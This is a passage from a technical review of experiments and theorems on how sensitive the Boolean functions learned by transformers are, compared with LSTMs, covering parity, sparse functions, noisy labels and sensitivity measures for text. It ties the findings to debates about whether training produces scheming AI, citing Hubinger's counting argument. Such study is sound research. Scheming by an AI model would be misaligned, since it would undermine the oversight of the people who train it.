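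They then bound the error on new inputs using PAC-Bayes theory, a method that turns a solution's tolerance of random noise in its weights into a guarantee about generalisation. Suppose a learner fits *m* training examples perfectly, and its solution has weights no larger, and a loss no sharper, than those of the construction. If Gaussian noise of variance σ² disturbs its weights, the expected error on new inputs of length *n* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

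$$\sigma^2\big(O(\omega D^3)+P\big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\left(\frac{O(D^3+\omega D\log^2 n)}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)} .$$

*P* accounts for changes in the curvature under the noise, and Σ measures how much the loss varies between inputs. A steeply curved solution makes the first term large unless σ² is small, but a small σ² increases the second term. Only more training examples can then offset the increase, so functions of higher degree need more data.

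The fully proved guarantee is too loose to be of practical use. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, it becomes informative at about 2 billion training examples, but there are only about a million such strings. The version that works with 8,192 examples replaces the proved limit on *P* with a measured estimate. Lintilhac and Shaikh also have to assume that training finds a solution at least as flat and as small as theirs, although the networks they trained met this condition comfortably. The curvature bound is an upper limit for one construction, so it shows that low-degree functions have flat solutions but doesn't rule out flat solutions of some other design for high-degree functions. Theorem 6 does rule them out on long inputs, for functions whose average sensitivity is proportional to *n*.

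### What the theorems assume

The main theorems about sensitivity apply to a fixed network as the input strings grow without limit. None of them gives the length at which parity becomes hard, so they can't predict that transformers would manage it at 20 bits and struggle at 40. Hahn and Rofin list this first among their work's limitations. The case of the first bit shows how much it matters.

Hahn and Rofin prove their results for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most large language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Positions near the start of the text therefore average over very few symbols, so the assumption that each symbol has a small share of the attention does not hold there. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders face different limits.

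The sensitivity theorems also cover only functions with a single output. A language model produces a long sequence and can read back what it has written, so it may be able to split a sensitive calculation into steps that each have low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin leave the sensitivity of functions that output whole sequences to future work.

Average sensitivity gives equal weight to all $2^n$ strings, but real inputs are a tiny and highly structured subset of them. A function can be very sensitive across all strings and almost insensitive on the ones that occur, or the reverse. Neither average sensitivity nor a count of sensitivity-zero inputs distinguishes these cases.

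The theorems establish little about training itself, which is their most important gap for arguments about what training produces. Hahn and Rofin describe the shape of the loss around a solution. Kövér and colleagues describe the volume of weights that compute a function, and argue that a function with no volume is very unlikely to emerge from training. This would follow directly if learning worked like Bayesian updating from randomly drawn weights, because updating on data can't give probability to a set that had none at the start. But gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and can in principle reach a region that a random draw would almost never hit. Vasudeva and colleagues describe learning speed, but only for linear attention in the kernel regime, and Lintilhac and Shaikh assume a learner that finds flat solutions. The claim that training seldom finds sharp or rare solutions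 therefore rests on experiments.

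## Experiments on sensitivity in small transformers

### Networks with random weights

The simplest experiments use untrained networks. A network with random weights computes some Boolean function, so sampling many of them shows which kinds of function take up most of the space of possible weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in this way, mostly on strings of 20 bits. For each combination of depth and width, they sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks and estimated each network's normalised average sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

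They drew the weights in four ways. Two used wide distributions, one uniform between −10 and 10 and the other normal with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were versions of Xavier initialisation, a common way of setting weights before training, which gives wider networks smaller weights. Its normal version gives a network of width *d* weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.06 at width 256. Uniform weights between −10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5.8, more than 90 times as large.

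With the wide ranges, most transformers had very low sensitivity. The LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still below the one half typical of a random Boolean function. With Xavier initialisation, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

The size of the weights probably explains why the gap shrinks. When weights are small, the output changes gradually with the input, so flipping a single bit seldom changes the answer in either architecture. Large weights remove this smoothness. In a transformer, attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so large weights make the scores very unequal, and nearly all the attention goes to one position. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that attention in their random transformers behaved much like hard attention, which can compute only functions of low average sensitivity. They offer this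 as a possible explanation, but it doesn't cover the LSTMs. An LSTM updates its memory at every symbol, so with large weights a change at any position may keep altering the memory until the end of the string, though this is conjecture.

Under uniform sampling, adding layers raised the sensitivity of both architectures, but transformers with 12 layers still leaned far more toward low sensitivity than recurrent networks with one layer. Transformers became less sensitive as they got wider and as the strings got longer, while LSTMs did not and remained highly sensitive even on 200-bit strings.

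Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for parity itself among random networks. There are $2^{32}$ Boolean functions on strings of five bits, so a function picked at random is parity with a probability of one in 4.3 billion. Among 10 million small LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed parity. Among 10 million transformers, none did. Zero hits in that many draws means, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 3 million, so parity takes up at least a hundred times less of the transformers' weight space than of the LSTMs'. (The sample was too small to show whether parity is rarer among transformers than among random functions.)

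The same researchers tabulated every output of 200,000 random networks on strings of seven bits, then found the smallest way to write each function as an OR of ANDs. Functions with low sensitivity tended to have short expressions. But the size of such an expression is a poor substitute for description length in general. Seven-bit parity, for example, can be computed by a very short program but needs 64 ANDs of seven bits each.

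Kövér and colleagues studied whole sensitivity profiles instead of averages. They used 100-bit strings and four initialisations: uniform between −1 and 1, normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the two Xavier versions. For each initialisation, they drew 500 transformers with two to six layers and estimated the profiles from sets of 10,000 strings. In all four cases, the great majority of strings had zero or near-zero sensitivity. The number of zero-sensitivity strings may therefore grow exponentially with length, much faster than their theorem guarantees.

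These networks had a small positive ε in layer normalisation, while the theorem about random weights assumes that ε is zero, so the experiment supports a general bias toward low sensitivity more than it supports the theorem itself. A sensitivity profile concentrated at zero is also ambiguous. A network that gives the same answer to almost every string has this profile, but majority also has it to a lesser degree, with sensitivity zero at about 84% of 100-bit strings. Some of the bias in random networks may just be a tendency to ignore the input.

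### Sensitivity during training

Training data can force a network to be sensitive. To see what happens when it doesn't, Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random 40-bit strings, gave each a random binary label, and trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of weights until they got every label right. Such a set almost never contains two strings that differ in a single bit (the expected number of such pairs is about 0.00002), so the labels don't directly constrain sensitivity. The trained network's sensitivity depends on how it extends the labels to strings outside the training set.

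Both the transformers and the LSTMs became more sensitive during training. Researchers had already seen ordinary feedforward networks learn simple functions first, so the rise is not special to transformers. But the transformers consistently reached zero training error at a lower sensitivity than the LSTMs across 15 datasets, with 100 trained models for each. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find this gap on the two sets of film reviews they also tried.

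This comparison is closer to the dispute about schemers than the comparison between random networks is, because many functions fit the 1,000 labels perfectly and the experiment measures which of them training selects. It also compares only networks that succeeded on their training data, which matters because a network that fails to learn can look biased toward simplicity. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, networks with some of the randomly chosen settings could not learn the labels, and their sensitivities stayed near zero.

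Sensitivity can also fall during training. Vasudeva and colleagues studied modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Transformers often show "grokking" on this task, fitting the training examples early and improving abruptly on new ones much later. Sensitivity keeps falling during the long period in between, while the training loss does not, so it measures progress that does not show up in the loss.

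That result concerns a different kind of sensitivity. Replacing either number with another below the modulus always changes the answer, so a network that has learned modular addition is as sensitive to replacements as it can be. The fall in sensitivity must therefore be in its response to small disturbances. Outside Boolean data, Vasudeva and colleagues usually measure sensitivity by adding a little noise to a token's vector and checking whether the prediction changes. The solution that generalises seems to tolerate such noise better than the memorised one. This isn't evidence about whether transformers avoid functions that depend on every input.

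### Learning full parity

Functions of differing sensitivity can fit randomly labelled data, but only a maximally sensitive network can generalise correctly on parity. Transformers' failure on 40-bit parity does not seem to be due to poor tuning. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried transformers with one to six layers and learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 on five datasets, while LSTMs learned the task easily over a range of settings. In a separate test on 30-bit parity, the LSTMs' accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose abruptly.

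The transformers had trouble even fitting the training strings, which a network could in principle do by memorising them. Lack of capacity is probably not the reason, because transformers in the same research memorised random labels for about 65,000 extracts from film reviews. The comparison is loose, though, because words give a network more ways to distinguish examples than zeros and ones do.

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every model trained on majority or on copying the first bit learned its task perfectly. Their sensitivity profiles also had the right shape: every string had a sensitivity of 1 for the first bit, and either 0 or about 50 for majority. Parity requires a sensitivity of 100 on every string. Training on parity produced strings with higher sensitivity, but the networks never reached the correct profile.

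Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 30 bits, well beyond the 20 or so that Bhattamishra and colleagues reported, so these results do not establish a length at which parity becomes impossible. One likely reason for the difference is that Hahn and Rofin used more data. Each of their runs used about 10 million random strings (10,000 steps of 1,024 strings), compared with the fixed set of 30,000 in the 40-bit experiment. But 10 million is less than 1% of all 30-bit strings, so the networks that succeeded at that length had not just memorised the answers.

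### Sharpness and length

To test whether sensitive functions also have sharp solutions at practical lengths, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean at lengths from 4 to 30 bits. They did ten runs for each function and length, and discarded those whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001. The networks had two layers and vectors of 128 entries, wide enough to meet the theorem's condition. To measure sharpness, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

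| Function | Average sensitivity | Change in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | *n* | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | order $\sqrt n$ | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 1/*n* | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

Sharpness rose with length about 28 times as fast for parity as for majority, and nearly 800 times as fast as for the first bit. It showed no significant trend for the mean. By about 30 bits, the parity networks had a sharpness close to 1, the theorem's lower bound for very long strings. So at least for this network and this amount of noise, the brittleness appears at lengths where training still works.

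The order of the four functions matches their average sensitivities but not their Fourier degrees, because majority on an odd number of bits has the same degree as parity.

Hahn and Rofin could not feasibly train comparable networks on parity for longer strings, but they did train networks on the other three functions, using vectors of only four entries to save computation. Sharpness increased with length for majority but hardly changed for the first bit and the mean. The theorem requires more than 24 entries for two-layer networks, so these runs extend the observed pattern but don't test the proof.

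In separate runs, Hahn and Rofin tested the claim that a sensitive function needs either large weights or strong amplification in layer normalisation. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights. Networks with smaller weights had stronger amplification for all four functions. Parity looked like the other three functions at five bits, but longer strings required larger weights or stronger amplification, as the theory predicts. The other three showed no such dependence on length in the range tested.

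### The moment a transformer learns parity

Hahn and Rofin also tracked training on 25-bit parity, averaging over 39 successful runs. The loss fell suddenly to zero, and at the same moment sharpness rose steeply and amplification jumped slightly. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and amplification grew exponentially to compensate, while sharpness fell somewhat and levelled off.

Sharpness would increase somewhat with any task. Before a network has learned parity, it gives nearly the same uncertain answer to every string, so small changes to its weights have little effect. Once its outputs differ from string to string, the same changes can make them less accurate. The level at which sharpness settles is therefore more informative than the increase. Without weight decay, sharpness ended lower, but after 100,000 steps it was still far above the level that networks quickly reach on low-sensitivity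 functions, so weight decay doesn't explain the sharpness of parity networks.

These runs also limit what one can conclude from sharpness. In theory, sharp solutions are hard to find, but with enough data and a short enough string, gradient descent reached one and stayed there. On this evidence, a policy that required high sensitivity would be disfavoured where flatter alternatives fit the same data, but not ruled out.

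### Filling in the rest of a function

Hahn and Rofin tested which function a transformer learns when flatter alternatives exist. They used strings of 10 bits, which have only 1,024 possible values, so a table can list the output for every input. They chose a random Boolean function, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of its values, and used the trained network to fill in the rest of the table.

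The completed tables had lower average sensitivity than the true functions, and the reduction was greatest when the training set was smallest. Filling in the missing entries by coin toss would leave the normalised sensitivity at one half on average, so the reduction comes from how the network generalises.

To compare sharpness, Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 entries of the true function and others on all 1,024 entries of the completed one, because the original network had seen only part of the table. The networks that fitted the completed function were less sharp. The result held across 10 random functions, 10 training sets of each size, and five new networks for each completed table. Sharpness was almost the same whether measured on the training strings alone or on all strings.

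This is direct evidence that transformers are biased toward less sensitive completions, and that those completions have flatter solutions. It doesn't show that training selects them because they are flatter. Low sensitivity and flatness occur together in these networks, so a third property, such as being quick to learn, could account for the selection. The experiment also didn't include LSTMs, so the evidence that the bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs comes from the earlier experiment with random labels on 40-bit strings.

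### From random weights to trained networks

Experiments on random weights and experiments on trained networks point the same way, but the first do not explain the second without a further assumption. Suppose someone trained by brute force, drawing random weights again and again until a network fitted the training set *S*. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function *f*, and let *P*(*S*) be the total probability of all functions that fit *S*. The chance of ending with *f* is then

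$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

if *f* fits the data, and zero if it doesn't. Functions that fit equally well would turn up in proportion to their shares of weight space, so any bias in random networks would carry over to trained ones.

Gradient descent could favour functions that are easy to reach over functions that take up a lot of parameter space. To connect random transformers to trained ones, Bhattamishra and colleagues cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021), which found that, for a range of architectures and datasets, stochastic gradient descent arrives at a function with about the same probability as randomly sampling parameters would. If that also holds for transformers on Boolean tasks, the low sensitivity of random transformers helps to explain the low sensitivity of trained ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues say only that training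 "could be biased" in this way.

The premise is hard to check directly on these tasks. If 1,000 labels are set by fair coin tosses, the probability that a randomly drawn network matches them all, averaged over labellings, is exactly $2^{-1000}$, whatever the architecture. Sampling networks until one matches is infeasible, so any test at this scale has to estimate the probabilities indirectly.

The gap between transformers and LSTMs also depends on how the random weights are chosen. It was large when weights were drawn from a wide range but small under Xavier initialisation. The networks in the random-label experiment started from Xavier initialisation, yet they ended with clearly different sensitivities. This doesn't contradict the premise, because functions that fit 1,000 random labels are a tiny and untypical part of what random networks compute, and the two architectures may differ more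 there than on average. But a histogram of untrained networks isn't enough to predict how trained ones behave, and training may well add a bias of its own.

The results also depend on the training algorithm, which is a further reason for caution. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get LSTMs or transformers to generalise on parity or sparse parity with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, LSTMs learned parity and transformers learned sparse parity. For a given architecture and initialisation, the share of weight space that computes a function is the same under both algorithms, so it cannot explain why Adam succeeds where plain gradient descent fails. The premise is about which function training finds once it fits the data, and does not cover whether training will fit the data.

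Theoretical work has since developed the brute-force picture. As Kövér and colleagues recount, *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) showed that when a network is drawn at random from those that fit the data, how well it generalises depends on the volume of weight space that computes the target function. *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2025) extended this to random draws that favour a good fit without requiring a perfect one. Both results concern networks drawn at random, so they strengthen the conclusion that follows if training resembles sampling, but they don't settle whether gradient descent does resemble it.

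Kövér and colleagues support the link by observing that trained transformers remain biased toward low sensitivity. This is consistent with the premise but weaker than it, because a bias can survive training even if functions don't appear in proportion to their volume. Their networks that copy the first bit have no sensitivity-zero strings, while random transformers have many, so training can change a sensitivity profile substantially. Proportional sampling could also produce this change, because 10,000 labelled examples exclude nearly every alternative function. Distinguishing the two accounts would require a task with several well-defined solutions, an estimate of each solution's volume, and a count of how often training finds each one.

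The counting version of Hubinger's argument needs a similar premise, that training favours whatever takes up more of weight space. Applying the argument therefore means counting weight settings rather than goals. Counting goals without considering the architecture is not a substitute, since even the share of weight space taken up by five-bit parity differs at least a hundredfold between LSTMs and transformers.

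## Functions that depend on few inputs

### How attention picks out a few positions

A function of a few fixed bits doesn't pose the same difficulty for attention as full parity, because the network can put nearly all its attention on those bits.

Suppose four positions out of *n* are relevant, and a head scores each of them *c* higher than every other position. Together, the four get this share of the attention:

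$$\frac{4e^{c}}{4e^{c}+n-4}.$$

With *c* = 5 and *n* = 40, the four relevant bits together get 94% of the attention, and each irrelevant bit gets about 0.16%. Flipping a relevant bit therefore moves the head's average by almost a quarter. This holds for any number of irrelevant bits as long as *c* grows with log *n*. At 800 bits, for example, a gap *c* of about 8.1 gives the same 94%. If the head averages only the values of the bits, the feed-forward network can convert the average into parity, as in Lintilhac and Shaikh's construction, or into majority. For a function that treats the four bits differently, the vectors must also encode position, so that the feed-forward network can tell from the average which of the four bits are on.

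Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved that a transformer can in principle learn sparse functions, which depend on only a few inputs, from few examples. Their main result is that a single attention head with weights of limited size can represent a sparse function, and that the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy on new inputs (the sample complexity) grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The proof limits how many substantially different functions such heads can produce on *m* examples of length *n*, and this limit grows with log(*mn*).

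Logarithmic growth is what one would hope for, because specifying *k* positions out of *n* takes about *k* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so doubling the length adds only *k* bits for the learner to find. If the data needed is proportional to log *n*, going from 100 symbols to 800 raises it by 45%, whereas it would rise eightfold if it were proportional to *n*. The guarantee requires the vectors that encode position to be fixed rather than learned. Many transformers learn them, which means more weights to set on longer inputs, and the dependence could then become linear.

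Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on the AND of three bits hidden among 100 to 800, and the number of examples the transformers needed was consistent with logarithmic growth in the total number of bits. But AND is an easy test, because each of the three relevant bits is correlated with the answer on its own, so a network can find them one at a time.

### The cost of finding the relevant bits

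If a label is the parity of four bits, knowing any three of them doesn't help predict it better than chance. A learner that finds only some of the relevant bits therefore makes no better predictions, so learning parity can require a prohibitive amount of computation even when there is plenty of data.

Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a known result that gradient-based methods need at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps to find *k* relevant bits among *n*, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to *k*. There are about 75 million ways to choose five bits from 100, more than 800 times the 91,390 ways to choose four from 40, although specifying the choice takes only about 10 more bits of information. With clean labels, an ordinary program can avoid the search by solving a system of linear equations, so the difficulty comes from gradient-based learning rather than the task itself.

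The sample complexity theorem bounds how much data a learner needs if it can find a good fit, but it does not bound how long training takes to find one.

### Sparse functions in practice

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, each labelled with the parity of the same four bits. The transformers generalised well. The LSTMs labelled every training string correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples.

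The researchers then mislabelled some of the training strings. With 5% to 20% of the labels wrong, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on new strings. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, for instance at 80% when a fifth were wrong, so they were giving the right answer even for the mislabelled strings. Some began to memorise the errors after much longer training.

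The same contrast appeared on other sparse functions:

| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits among 40, with or without wrong labels | Generalise | Memorise, at chance on new strings |
| Majority of 5 bits among 50 to 200, with 10–30% wrong labels | Near-perfect on new strings | Below 75% at the longer lengths |
| Copy one bit among 100 to 700, with 10–30% wrong labels | Near-perfect on new strings | Below 75% at the longer lengths |
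| Random functions of 5 bits among 50, with 10% wrong labels | Perfect on all 10 datasets | Struggle to exceed 75% |
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggle even to fit the training strings | Generalise |

For the random functions, Bhattamishra and colleagues chose five positions and randomly assigned a label to each of the 32 combinations of bits at those positions. LSTMs could learn some of these functions from clean labels on strings shorter than 150 bits, and they also learned the parity of four bits among 20.

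One experiment combined full and sparse parity in a single task. The inputs were 30-bit strings. If the first bit was 1, the label was the parity of the whole string, and if it was 0, the label was the parity of four fixed bits. Half of the 15,000 training strings followed each rule. On new strings, the LSTMs were almost always right under the full-parity rule and at chance under the sparse one, and the transformers showed the reverse. The transformers' training accuracy stopped at about 75%, which is what a network would get by learning one half of the data and guessing on the other, so they had not even memorised the full-parity examples.

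Transformers do not always learn sparse functions. On parity of four bits among 40, they could learn from as few as 2,500 examples in under 10,000 training steps, but with 1,000 examples they overfitted in every run, memorising the labels instead of learning the rule. In principle, 1,000 clean labels are far more than enough to identify the rule, since the chance that any of the other 91,389 four-bit parities fits them all is negligible. Some of the deeper transformers also overfitted with 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

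Bhattamishra and colleagues confirmed that transformers could learn every function of three bits among 50, even with 10% of the labels wrong, but could not get them to generalise well with five relevant bits among 100. A function of five bits among 100 is still very sparse, so the claim that transformers are biased toward sparse functions needs a qualification about size.

### Low sensitivity does not explain the success

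Sparse functions have low sensitivity, which transformers favour. Bhattamishra and colleagues' sensitivity experiments led them to try sparse functions, but they say that this bias is "not a direct explanation" of why transformers learn them, though the two could be related.

The bias toward low sensitivity could explain little by itself. A function that answers "even" on every 40-bit string except the 15,000 or so training strings labelled "odd" fits all 30,000 examples, and its average sensitivity is about one millionth. The average sensitivity of four-bit parity is 4, so a learner that selected only for low average sensitivity would choose this lookup table over the true rule. The theorem about random weights also counts against the explanation, since it excludes sparse parity on long enough strings. The LSTMs did memorise, but not in the low-sensitivity way the lookup table does. When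 they overfitted sparse functions, they became much more sensitive than the target, whereas the transformers' sensitivity matched it.

Bhattamishra and colleagues expect that transformers find sparse parities by a mechanism like the one *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes for feedforward networks, but they leave the details open. They also don't know why LSTMs overfit. Learned position vectors probably don't explain the difference, because in their experiments transformers also generalised with fixed ones and LSTMs still failed with learned ones. With stronger regularisation, meaning penalties that discourage a network from fitting noise, the LSTMs took longer to fit the training data but still memorised it. When the regularisation was stronger still, they could not fit the data at all.

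This may be partly because the tasks suit the architectures differently. A machine that reads one symbol at a time needs only two states for full parity, "even so far" and "odd so far". For sparse parity, it must also track its position in the string, which takes many more states. A transformer can access every position directly, so it doesn't need to count symbols to find the relevant ones.

This reading fits a negative result from the same research. Bhattamishra and colleagues scattered a meaningless symbol, 2, among the zeros and ones, so that the strings varied in length. The label still depended on the same few bits, counted after removing every 2. If the third bit matters, for example, it is the fourth symbol in 12002212 but the sixth in 2102202221, so a head that attends to a fixed position would often read the wrong symbol.

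On these strings, transformers kept their advantage only when the lengths hardly varied. With five relevant bits, both architectures generalised on short inputs, up to about 40 symbols for parity and 100 for majority, but not on longer ones. The transformers also seemed to need causal masking, the restriction on attention used in decoders, which may help them count. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that these results do not support their hypothesis that transformers work well because they have a stronger bias toward simple functions.

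The result limits what the fixed-length experiments imply about language. In ordinary text, the words that determine an answer are seldom in fixed positions. Attention can also select a symbol by its identity, which may be enough if a distinctive word determines the answer. It is less clear that transformers favour functions that depend on few inputs when finding those inputs depends on everything before them.

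### When the sparse solution is the more sensitive one

On Boolean inputs, sparse functions always have low average sensitivity, so it is hard to tell which property a network responds to. Vasudeva and colleagues built a task to separate the two properties, using tokens instead of bits. Every sequence has one of two labels, and either of two rules predicts the label perfectly.

Each label has one reliable token, which appears only in sequences with that label. Each label also has 16 or 20 redundant tokens. These can appear in any sequence, but a sequence contains more of its own label's redundant tokens than of the other label's. The remaining tokens are irrelevant. A network can classify a sequence by its reliable token, which is the sparse solution, or by which label has more redundant tokens in it. For this task, sensitivity is the probability that the prediction changes when a random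 token replaces a randomly chosen one in the sequence.

| Copies of the reliable token | Redundant tokens for and against the label | Sensitivity of the reliable-token rule | Sensitivity of the vote | Rule the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 for, 2 against | 0 | 0.2878 | Reliable token |
| 1 | 12 for, 5 against | 0.0339 | 0 | Vote |

When the reliable token appears three times and the vote is three to two, replacing one token can tie or reverse the vote. It can't change the answer of the rule that looks for the reliable token, because at least two copies remain. When the reliable token appears only once and the vote is twelve to five, a single replacement can remove the reliable token, but at worst it narrows the vote to eleven to six.

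To find out which rule a network had learned, Vasudeva and colleagues tested it on sequences that contained the other label's reliable token. With three copies, accuracy fell to zero, so the network was following the reliable token and ignoring the vote. With one copy, accuracy stayed high. Consistent with this, attention weights were highest on the reliable token with three copies and on the redundant tokens with one. The network learned the less sensitive rule both times, although the sparse rule was always available.

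The experiment shows that a transformer doesn't always learn a sparse solution. It is weaker evidence that sensitivity determines which solution the transformer learns, because the two conditions also differ in how strongly each kind of token signals the label. Suppose a linear model adds up one weight per token and starts with all its weights at zero. After one step of gradient descent on this task, the reliable token's contribution to the score is proportional to the square of its number of copies. The redundant tokens' contribution is proportional to the square of the winning margin, divided by the number of redundant tokens per label. These quantities are 9 and 0.06 in the first condition, and 1 and 2.45 in the second. The linear model therefore initially favours the same rule as the transformer in each condition, although its first step involves no preference about sensitivity.

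The network also had only one layer with a single attention head, and Vasudeva and colleagues did not compare it with another architecture on this task. A clearer test would vary the sensitivity of the two rules while keeping their signals equally strong.

### Learning from noisy inputs

The wrong labels in the sparse experiments made training harder but did not change which function fits best. Even if 20% of labels are wrong, the true function agrees with more labels over the whole range of inputs than any other function does. Errors in the inputs, by contrast, can make a simpler function the best predictor.

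The AND of three bits shows how this happens. Suppose the label is computed from a clean string, and each bit then flips with probability 25% before the learner sees it. If the learner sees 111, the original was 111 with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so "no" is the better guess. It is also the better guess for every other string. The best predictor therefore always answers "no" and has a sensitivity of zero. It is right 87.5% of the time, while applying the true rule to the noisy string is right 85.5% of the time.

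Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied what transformers learn from such data. If each bit flips with probability *p*, the best predictor from a noisy string *z* is

$$f^*(z)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_S (1-2p)^{|S|}\,\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(z)\Big).$$

This is the Fourier expansion of the true function *f*, with the weights of large groups shrunk in the same way as in the formula for noise stability. Shrinking them usually makes the result less sensitive. For a Boolean function drawn at random on many bits, Peters and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of the best predictor is approximately

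$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right).$$

Without noise this is *n*/2, the value for the random function itself. The normalised value falls from 0.50 to 0.43 when 10% of the bits flip, 0.34 at 20%, and 0.24 at 30%. The result holds on average but has exceptions. Peters and colleagues found no exceptions among functions of up to four bits or among several million random functions of five to eight bits, but they constructed one, a weighted vote of six bits.

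Parity, and majority on an odd number of bits, are special cases in which the best predictor from noisy inputs is the true function itself. Peters and colleagues trained 300 networks of each architecture at each noise level on 2,000 noisy strings. The label was the majority of five bits among 20 or 40, or of three among 50. At modest noise levels, the median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy and beat the best of the 300 LSTMs. On parity of four bits among 20, with 5,000 training strings, most networks of both kinds failed, but some transformers recovered the rule from noisy inputs and almost no LSTMs did. The signal in the parity task is weak because, if 20% of the bits flip, the parity of the noisy bits matches the true label only 56% of the time.

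Random sparse functions gave a different result. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 functions that depended on five to seven of ten bits, with flip rates between 0 and 30%, and trained a transformer on 5,000 noisy strings for each function. The transformers predicted the labels of new noisy strings almost as well as possible and hardly overfitted. But on clean strings, they reproduced the true function only when it was close to the best noisy predictor in both sensitivity and accuracy. They did worse as the gap in sensitivity grew.

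This doesn't yet show a bias, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. A larger gap in sensitivity tends to go with a larger gap in accuracy on the noisy data, and any learner that minimises its errors will then move away from the true function. Transformers that learned the simpler function in these cases did so because training rewarded it.

### A function designed as a trap

To separate the two influences, Peters and colleagues searched for a function with almost the same accuracy on noisy data as a less sensitive competitor. The function they chose depends on eight of 14 bits and outputs 1 exactly when three or four of those eight are 1s. They flipped each bit with probability 20% and trained on 10,000 strings.

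The best predictor from the noisy strings follows from this definition. It outputs one when two, three or four of the bits are ones, so it differs from the true function only on strings with exactly two. Its average sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the true function. On noisy strings, it is right about 62.4% of the time, and the true function is right about 62.0% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 strings, chance variation in that gap is almost as large as the gap, so the training data provide little evidence for choosing one function over the other.

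The transformers moved toward the simpler function. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training strings. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss equal to −λ times the network's sensitivity, which rewards more sensitive solutions. The paper's abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula has the opposite effect. With λ at about 1, the transformers came much closer to the true function.

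This is better evidence about sensitivity than a correlation across thousands of functions, because the researchers changed the preference directly and the outcome changed too. It also shows that the transformers could learn the true function from these data. But the intervention worked only for a narrow range of λ, and on a single function chosen for the purpose. It did not help with the majority of four bits among 30 when 32% of the bits flipped. In that case the best noisy predictor is much more accurate than the true function, so the reward for sensitivity had to outweigh both the data and the bias.

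These experiments used heavy noise. At flip rates below about 10%, the true function was usually the best predictor for the random sparse functions, and Peters and colleagues note that natural datasets may not contain enough noise to make the best predictor differ from the true function. The experiments also flipped each bit independently. If errors tend to occur together, the best predictor can be more sensitive than the true function, and a preference for low sensitivity would then lead a network away from the best fit to its training data.

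## Sensitivity measured on real data and pretrained models

### Small changes to a sentence

A model's measured sensitivity on text depends on which word replacements the researcher allows. A bit can change in only one way, but a word has thousands of possible replacements, most of which turn the sentence into nonsense.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, let a language model choose replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. Suppose *f* scores a film review *x* from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and *P* is a set of word positions in the review. The language model refills those positions several times, and the sensitivity of *f* to *P* is the variance of the resulting scores:

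$$s(f,x,P)=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\;\big|\;X\text{ agrees with }x\text{ outside }P\big).$$

When a bit's two values are equally likely, the variance is 1 if flipping the bit changes the output and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the same count as before.

The language model's replacements for one adjective in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" all kept the review positive, so the sensitivity to that word was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" ranged from "honest" to "bleak", and the sensitivity was 0.58.

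Changing a whole phrase can reverse a verdict when changing any one of its words cannot. A different set of three adjectives could make the first review negative, for example. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide the sentence into non-overlapping groups of words, add up the sensitivities of the groups, and take the division that gives the largest total. They call this block sensitivity:

$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}s(f,x,P_i).$$

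The measure roughly counts how many separate parts of a text could each change the answer. Searching all groups of words is infeasible for long sentences, so the reported figures come from a limited set, mostly short runs of adjacent words, and are underestimates. On 20 short reviews, a full search was possible and raised the average from 1.35 to 1.59.

### Which language tasks are sensitive

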